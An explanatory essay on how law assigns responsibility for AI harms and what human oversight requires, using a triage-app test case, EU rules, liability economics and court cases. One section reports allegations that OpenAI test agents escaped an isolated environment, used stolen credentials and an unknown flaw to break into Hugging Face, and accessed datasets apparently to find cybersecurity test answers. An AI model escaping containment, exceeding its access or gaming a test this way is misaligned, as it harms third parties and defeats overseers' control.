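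Lutnick's process met few of those conditions. His letter was private and gave no reasons. Kessler said other departments had conducted no review and that none was necessary. He also said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. Members of Congress wrote on 18 June to ask which laws Commerce was relying on and whether it had followed the required notice procedure (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

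The secrecy matters more because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. His remarks don't show that the order was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted the same way. But outsiders can't easily tell a justified order from a vindictive one without seeing the evidence or the standard. The same secrecy could hide favouritism in the choice of trusted partners, for example if one political party, but not its rival, got a powerful model before an election.

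Speed and secrecy can be reasonable at first, because a jailbreak may spread while officials consult and publishing the details would help attackers. Neither rules out later review by a court. Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's claims about installed copies because she had Emil Michael's memo and evidence of how the system worked. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and judicial review. Under such a law, Commerce could still have taken Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening, but it would have had to defend its reasons before a judge.

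## How the law assigns responsibility: by title, by role or by control

A government order can stop a model from doing more harm, but it does not compensate the people the model has already hurt. To compensate them, the law has to determine who is responsible for the harm. That could be whoever holds title to the model, whoever has a certain role in supplying it, or whoever controlled what it did. These rules all identify the same company if one company does everything, but they can identify different ones if several share the work.

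### A test case

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model. A small software firm fine-tunes it on nurses' notes and builds it into an app that tells people with symptoms whether they need to go to hospital. The firm sells the app under its own name. A woman types that she has pressure in her chest and an ache in her jaw, and the app tells her to rest. She is having a heart attack, and the delay in treatment leaves her with permanent heart damage.

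The firm wrote the system prompt, keeps the logs and could switch the app off within a minute. The developer can't see or change the app. But either company might have caused the bad answer. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to copy the nurses' reassuring tone, or the original model may always have been poor at recognising heart attacks in women. To find out, someone would have to test both versions, but the woman has access only to the original.

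### Responsibility by role

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what each company does in the supply chain. *Article 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reproduces the definition of a provider: a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

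The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product. The firm turned a model into a system, so it is the provider of the app, and the developer is the provider only of the model. The woman is not a deployer, because she used the app for herself. If a hospital had used the app to sort its patients, the hospital would be a deployer with its own duties, including some on human oversight.

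Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high risk. The app almost certainly qualifies, either as an emergency triage system, which the Act lists, or as a medical device. The firm would have to manage the app's risks, test its accuracy and document how it works.

Under Article 25, a company can take on the provider's duties for a system that somebody else made. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high risk. The law firm Freshfields gives a general chatbot as an example of the last case. A pharmacy chain that sold the triage app under its own brand would become a provider even if it did not know how the app worked, although a contract could leave the duties with the app's original provider.

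This rule assigns responsibility by the name on the product rather than by control of the system. This is practical because a patient or a regulator can read the name, while the details of who can retrain or stop the system are usually in private contracts. But the named company may lack the information it needs to carry out its duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, is meant to close that gap. When a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

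However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms can therefore leave the new provider to meet all the duties without the original provider's help. The exception is defensible, since a company that built a recipe chatbot should not have to support everyone who wants to use it for medicine. The new provider can also read the terms and choose a different system. But developers have an obvious reason to include such a sentence every time.

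A parallel rule covers companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system. They and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The rule's exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, so on its face the rule applies to the developer in the test case. It suits a negotiated sale better than a download. The triage firm may never have had any contact with the developer, and their only written agreement may be a standard licence with no mention of heart attacks.

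None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or access to public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also covers Article 25 because it is in the same part of the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 25* shows.

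Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the firm launched its app in 2026 and never changed its design significantly, the duties might never apply. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it gives the firm a reason not to replace an ageing model with a better one.

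Even if the AI Act applied in full, it would not entitle the woman to compensation. Regulators enforce it through fines and orders, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI. The Act could still help her indirectly, because proof that the firm broke a safety rule can support a claim for compensation under other laws.

The roles may also become harder to apply to AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system with stable risks and a clear division of roles among the people involved. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when an agent plans its own steps and uses other companies' tools. If the triage app asked another firm's agent to book an ambulance and the booking failed, each company could be the provider of a system that had worked as designed.

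### When fine-tuning creates a new model

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If every act of fine-tuning created a new model, thousands of small firms and hobbyists would have these duties.

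The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁴. If the triage firm's fine-tuning took 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of that threshold, the firm would still be the provider of its app, but not of the model inside it.

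It is less clear who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even though it did not make the change. There may be an exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name. Orrick points out that there may then be no one who updates the model's documentation, although training on new data can give the model different biases and risks.

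Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. In the experiments that Casper and colleagues reviewed, dozens of training steps were enough to remove a model's safeguards, far below any such threshold. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, that regulators favor properties such as computing power because they are easy to define and measure, even though they are poor guides to the harm a model might do in a particular use. They would rather regulate the uses.

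The Commission could reply that the Act already does this, because the triage app's purpose makes it high risk however little training the firm did. That answer works for the app but not for someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result without a stated purpose. The change is too small to create a new model, and there is no high-risk system to regulate, so neither set of duties clearly applies to that person.

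Some open models are exempt from part of the documentation duties. The trade news site PPC Land reports that, to qualify, a model's licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it without commercial restrictions. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it requires personal data in exchange for access and uses that data for anything other than security. Meta's Llama licences, which require the largest companies to ask for separate permission, would probably not qualify. Models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, can't use the exemption.

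The exemption rewards openness, and published weights let outsiders test a model themselves, but they don't replace a list of known faults. In the test case, an exempt developer might have known that its model missed heart attacks in women, and these provisions would not have required it to prepare a document that would have warned the firm.

### Responsibility by control

The July amendments also introduced the idea of control into the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through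 a web interface, could also track and report misuse. For other providers, the corrections considered reasonable depend partly on how they released the system, including whether it was open source. The European Union thus expects a company that still controls its system to do more continuing work than one that has given copies away.

Control matters more in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which deals with compensation. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly including software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of property or the destruction of personal data files, so a wrongly refused loan would not count. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to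 the injured person.

Under the directive's definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer has control when it makes a modification or adds a component, including a software update, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control when it can supply updates or upgrades, itself or through another company.

Control mainly determines how long the manufacturer is responsible for the product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within the manufacturer's control. Courts may also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026)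 cites this provision as evidence that the law already expects products to change.

In the test case, the firm is the app's manufacturer. If the app was defective, the firm is liable even if it was careful and even if the fault came from the original model. If it learned in March that the app missed heart attacks, and the woman used the app in June, it can't argue in its defence that the fault was unknown at launch. The directive doesn't itself order anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by its failure to issue a necessary one.

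The developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The woman could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. But she would have to show that the model itself was defective, not just the firm's version of it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that published the model would not be liable under it. Courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid API.

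It is also uncertain whether that developer still has "control" after publishing the weights. It can supply an update, which seems to satisfy the second part of the definition. But it can't make anyone install the update, and the preamble says a manufacturer should not be liable where installation is beyond its control. The legal test is looser than effective control, because a developer could meet it just by being able to offer a new version.

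The first part of the definition raises a similar problem. An open licence permits anyone to modify the model, which looks like consent to the triage firm's fine-tuning, so the developer might have to answer for changes it never saw. A developer would point to the preamble, under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connected component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. An express licence goes further than that, but treating it as consent to every change would make publishing weights very risky. The more sensible reading is probably that general permission to modify a model is not consent to a particular modification. A firm that substantially modifies the model and puts it on the market would then become the manufacturer of the modified version.

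The woman faces a further obstacle, because the directive's preamble says information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The triage firm could argue that its app likewise only gave bad advice. The better answer is that the app is software made to assess symptoms, and it assessed hers badly. Unlike the newspaper's tip, which was the same for every reader, the app's answer depended on what the woman typed. But the Court decided the newspaper case under the old directive and has not yet applied the new one to a chatbot.

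The new rules do partly make up for the fact that she can't see the fine-tuned weights or the logs. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the app was defective if the firm refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

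### Control over personal data

Data protection law has tried for longer to make responsibility follow control. British law, like EU law, distinguishes between a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data on a controller's instructions. The controller has most of the duties, so when a policyholder tells the insurer's assistant about her kitchen, a closed model's developer would prefer to be the processor, with the insurer as controller.

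When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on the question in 2024, several developers accepted that they were controllers while building a model but argued that they had too little influence over its later use to be controllers then. The ICO disagreed, saying that a developer's choices about training data, design and safeguards shape how the model handles data after deployment, so deployers of closed models may not have "meaningful control and influence" over all of that processing. It concluded that developers and deployers are often joint controllers, though this doesn't make each responsible for everything.

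The ICO also said that the roles depend on what each party does, whatever the contract says. A developer therefore couldn't avoid its duties by calling itself a processor in its standard terms. A developer that uses customers' data to improve its own models is a controller for that work, even if the customers benefit. In McCabe's example of the bank's fraud detection system, the supplier would have duties towards the people whose transactions it learned from, regardless of what its contract with the bank said about ownership.

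The ICO's initial analysis is a regulator's interpretation, not a measurement of how much control deployers have. The consultation drew only 16 responses, and five of the seven survey respondents agreed with the analysis. Some industry respondents objected that joint control causes confusion and that the stronger party could push its obligations onto the weaker one. The second objection supports the ICO's proposal to look beyond the contract.

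The triage firm runs its own copy of the model, so the developer never receives the woman's message, and the firm is probably the only controller of that data. If the firm had used a closed model through an API, the developer would probably share the responsibility. Choosing an open model gives the firm more control over patients' data and more of the blame if it mishandles that data.

### Liability regardless of control

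A rule based on control requires someone to work out who had control. A simpler rule would make the owner pay for any harm regardless of precautions, as the keeper of an escaped tiger must. But a rule based purely on title would work badly for AI models, because title to weights is uncertain and a developer could disclaim ownership of a model while continuing to profit from it. In the test case, the developer might own the original weights and the firm its changes to them, so a court would still have to decide which part had caused the harm.

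The more practical version is strict liability for the business that develops or uses the model, based on what the business does rather than what it owns. Under negligence, the usual basis for an injury claim, a company instead pays only if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers disagree about how well negligence suits AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha and colleagues answer that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and that a company can't use the unpredictability of AI agents as an excuse because everyone knows they sometimes act in unexpected ways.

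Their answer is convincing for the triage app, because anyone could have predicted that the app would sometimes miss a heart attack, even if nobody could have predicted its exact reply. It is less convincing for the developer of a general-purpose model, who could foresee almost any kind of harm from some use of the model but can't take precautions against all of them.

Vicarious liability also makes a business pay without proof that it was careless. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them well. It doesn't need to have controlled the particular act, though its right to direct the work is traditionally part of what makes someone an employee. The comparison with AI is incomplete because vicarious liability passes one person's wrong on to another, and a model is not a legal person that can commit a wrong.

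California has taken a narrower step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the woman sued in California, neither the developer nor the firm could use that defense.

AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. The developer could blame the firm's fine-tuning, and the firm could blame the original model. The law limits the argument to what people and companies did, but it leaves the court to divide responsibility between them.

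### Why liability might produce control

Supporters of strict liability can argue that a rule based on control rewards companies for having no control. Suppose the triage app has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an injury that costs €1 million, an expected loss of €20,000. For €8,000 a year, the firm could test the app on heart attack cases and have a nurse review doubtful answers. This would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to €5,000.

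Under strict liability, the firm's costs are €20,000 without the tests and the nurse and €13,000 with them (the €8,000 plus the remaining €5,000), so it pays for both. Now suppose the firm is liable only if it had control, and a court would treat the testing and reviewing as proof of control. The firm then pays €13,000 if it takes the precautions and nothing if it stays ignorant, so the rule makes the safer choice more expensive.

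A well-designed control rule can avoid much of this by counting the control a company could reasonably have had as well as the control it used. The Product Liability Directive does this when it holds manufacturers liable for not supplying safety updates they were able to supply. Courts then have to decide what a reasonable company could have done, which they don't have to do under strict liability.

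Strict liability also affects whether companies sell a product at all. A firm that would be liable for every injury may decide not to offer a triage app it can't make safe enough, whereas a firm liable only for carelessness can take reasonable care and leave patients to bear the remaining losses. This is a main point of the economist Steven Shavell's 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and it applies well to open-weight models. A developer can't recall weights it has already published, but the prospect of liability can make it test the model more thoroughly beforehand or decide not to publish.

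The argument fails where a company can neither acquire control nor reasonably avoid the activity. A small clinic that depends on a closed model can't inspect the weights or make the developer retrain them. It can add its own checks or stop using the model, but beyond that, liability only adds to its costs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects more generally that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. The paper would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, but give suppliers a share based on their knowledge, their contribution to the risk and their ability to prevent harm.

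Strict liability also works poorly against companies that can't pay. If the triage firm has only €200,000 to lose, its expected loss is €4,000 a year without precautions and €1,000 with them. Saving €3,000 doesn't justify spending €8,000 on precautions, and a woman with a €1 million injury would recover a fifth of it at most. Compulsory insurance could solve both problems if insurers charged careless firms more. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Their paper proposes a technical system for doing so, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but insurers do need some record of what an agent did and for whom.

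### What courts have decided

Courts and tribunals have so far readily rejected the idea that software is responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal did not need to decide who had built the chatbot or whether the airline could have predicted its answer.

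In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. Blycha and colleagues note that Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that claim succeeds, a supplier could be directly responsible for decisions that employers hand over to its software. Lin did not find in that ruling that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

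### The states' cases against OpenAI

Several American states have sued OpenAI, and their cases rest on different ideas of responsibility. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, including risks to children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI did not immediately comment but had previously denied wrongdoing.

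Florida sued Sam Altman personally as well as five OpenAI companies. A chief executive is not normally liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, so the claim against Altman will probably depend on what he knew and did. The strict liability claim against the companies could succeed without such proof, if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a defective product.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Such claims depend on what a company told the public, so a state can bring them without first establishing who controlled a particular answer.

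California's case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 its AI agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

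The remaining claims are allegations from a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes and obstructed the state's investigation.

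OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as anyone could. But that could also suggest the danger was well known, which would support Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

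The EU's rules would fit these events badly because the AI Act largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market, and the Product Liability Directive covers only products that have been put on the market or into service. California relies instead on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interference with rights that a community shares. Public nuisance doesn't require a product, a sale or a customer. Its breadth lets the state act before a worse incident but gives companies less guidance about what they must do.

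The complaint's main argument is that OpenAI controlled the models and the tests. It had trained the models, configured the tests and run them on its own systems, so it could have isolated the models better, watched them more closely or not tested them at all. Bonta alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The agents' ability to act alone is part of the accusation rather than a defence to it. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents if Hugging Face sued for its losses, but the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it is less clear how it applies when the state sues.

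The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also asks the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost the company far more.

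Bonta sued both OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which doesn't train or run the models. If the court holds the Foundation liable because its safety committee could have ordered better safeguards, it will be applying a rule based on control. Holding the Foundation liable merely because it owns part of the company would be much closer to a rule based on title, and much harder to justify under ordinary company law.

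## What an overseer needs, and how each arrangement measures up

Liability gives a company a reason to supervise its AI, but someone there must also be able to do it. Suppose a hospital gets 2,000 patient messages a day through its website, and an AI assistant sorts them into urgent messages, which go straight to a doctor, and routine ones, which can wait. According to *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, health systems are already exploring this kind of triage as message volumes grow. The hospital assigns a nurse to oversee the assistant, but the assignment alone doesn't enable her to do so.

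### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer can reduce risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The nurse has it if she can move a message into the urgent queue or switch the assistant off, but not if the stop button is broken or nobody reads her reports.

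Epistemic access means knowing enough to decide well. The nurse has to know how the assistant tends to fail, what it is doing now and what would happen if she stepped in. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole call being "informed", which has probability *E* in their model.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may find the work so dull that their mind wanders however hard they try. The design of the job is then more at fault than the person.

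An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. If the nurse's manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, she has a reason not to look for more urgent cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager may have to both correct unfair rankings and invite only the candidates who look best.

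The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. On this view, the bank branch manager who could neither see nor change the loan model was not an effective overseer and did not deserve the blame. People in that position seem to feel the same way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and were less causally connected to a drone crash than overseers who had one.

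Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree and deliberately don't say how much of each is enough. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool that ranks university applicants may only need a person who can disregard its ranking. This flexibility is sensible, but whoever applies the test must decide how much is enough, which is the hardest question.

### What Article 14 requires

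The EU AI Act has its own list. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
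- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Sterz and colleagues match the first and third items to epistemic access, and the last two to causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias involves both knowledge and self-control. Intentions have hardly any counterpart in the law, because it regulates what people do rather than what they want, though the threat of fines gives companies a reason to care. A separate article requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

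The list also covers the system's output but not its input. If the hospital's software cut off long messages after 200 words, a nurse who saw only the label "routine" could not know that the assistant had never received the part about chest pain.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

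For other systems, it is unclear what would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the nurse has a manual, a training certificate and a stop button, but only a trial would show how many urgent cases she finds that the system missed.

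### Why assigned overseers miss errors

That matters because many systems depend on people to catch mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve each decision without reviewing it. Others tell officials to use their own discretion. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily.

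Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the risk scores they receive, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. People also sometimes trust an algorithm's wrong advice more when it comes with an explanation of how the algorithm reached it.

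Oversight is difficult partly because agencies ask staff to find mistakes in algorithms chosen because they predict better than those staff do. Judging somebody else's prediction can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

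People who found the mistake spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A recent failure also seemed to help. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, but it suggests that alertness wears off quickly once the system appears to be working. Success varied from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so 39 per cent is not a general measure of human oversight.

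Medical training doesn't reliably prevent such errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In an older study, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 per cent. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the radiologists faced more errors than they would with a good commercial product.

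Other results are more encouraging. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which wrong AI advice did not mislead clinicians, although people without medical training deferred to it. The clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had interviewed the patient first. This suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

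*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A nurse who knows her patients might do better than the participants, and one at the end of a night shift might do worse. The hospital would have to measure how often its own staff catch errors, for instance by slipping known mistakes into the messages they check.

Green's other objection, which would apply even if overseers were good at the job, is that a rule putting a person in charge of checking also gives others someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not decided to buy the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

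Green would therefore require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it well enough to improve the results. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the system. This would be slow, and an agency might keep a worse manual process in the meantime. But it addresses the people with the most causal power, who can decide not to adopt the system.

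### The accountability horizon

Even a nurse who caught every error might never learn what caused them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that.

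Suppose the hospital buys its assistant from a software firm, which gets the model through a cloud company. The hospital knows the software firm and may know the cloud company, but it may not know which developer's model it is using, let alone which version. The developer may not know that its model is sorting messages about chest pain. A risk assessment needs to cover both how the model was made and how it is used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single company knows or controls enough of both to assess the risks reliably.

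*Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions to the model, in a system prompt, but can see only the ones it added. If the software firm told the model to keep the urgent queue short, the hospital would see only that more messages were going into the routine queue.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why suppliers don't pass on knowledge of a risk. They may want to keep it confidential, they may not know they have created it, or it may arise only when several companies' products work together. A duty to disclose helps when a supplier wants confidentiality, but not when the risk arises from a combination of products, because nobody has the relevant fact to disclose until the system is in use.

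Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to see further along the AI supply chain. Companies could track how data moves between them, and developers could ask customers what they intend to do with a model, much as banks check their clients. Under EU data protection law, people can also ask who has received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know may only be able to name broad categories of recipient.

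The hospital can discover that its assistant is making more mistakes without seeing the whole chain, by comparing the assistant's answers with a nurse's judgement. It needs to see more of the chain to find out why the mistakes increased and who can fix them.

### A model change at the hospital

Suppose the assistant normally misses urgent cases in 0.5 per cent of messages, or 10 a day. A change to the model raises this to 2 per cent, or 40 a day. The hospital's staff check 50 messages a day, picked at random.

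Over ten days they check 500 messages. They would expect to find 2.5 missed cases under the old model and 10 under the new one. Actual counts vary by chance, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, describes how much. If the expected number of errors is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = e^−λ × λ^*k* / *k*!

Suppose the hospital raises an alarm if staff find seven or more errors in ten days. The chance of an alarm, which is 1 minus the total chance of zero to six errors, is about 87 per cent if the model has changed (λ = 10) and about 1.4 per cent if it has not (λ = 2.5). By the end of those ten days, the new model has missed about 300 more urgent cases than the old one would have, nearly all in messages that nobody checked.

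An alarm at five errors would catch the change 97 per cent of the time, but the chance of a false alarm in any ten-day period would rise to 11 per cent, or about four false alarms a year. If staff checked 200 messages a day instead, they would reach 500 in two and a half days, after about 75 extra missed cases, but the checking would take four times as much of their time.

These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognised only 40 per cent, close to the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, they would find on average one error before the change and four after it. An alarm set at seven errors would then catch the change only 11 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to four would raise this to 57 per cent, with a 1.9 per cent chance of a false alarm. The hospital would do better to improve its checking, perhaps by having two nurses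 judge each message before they see the assistant's label.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### The same change under three arrangements

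With API access, the change may come without warning, as earlier tests of hosted models showed. After an alert, the hospital has to work out whether the model changed, a filter changed, somebody edited a prompt, or patients began writing about different things. It can test the last possibility by resending some old messages, since new topics wouldn't explain why the assistant now gets those wrong.

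The hospital also has to rule out its own staff as the cause. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when an organisation's decision rules move into informal instructions to AI agents. Such rules may have no owner, version history or record of tests. If a manager reworded the prompt and kept no copy of the old one, the hospital could spend days questioning its supplier about a fault the manager had caused.

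If the hospital's own prompt did not cause the problem, only its suppliers can say what changed. In the meantime, the hospital can add a rule that sends any message mentioning chest pain to a nurse. It can go back to the old model only if the developer still offers it.

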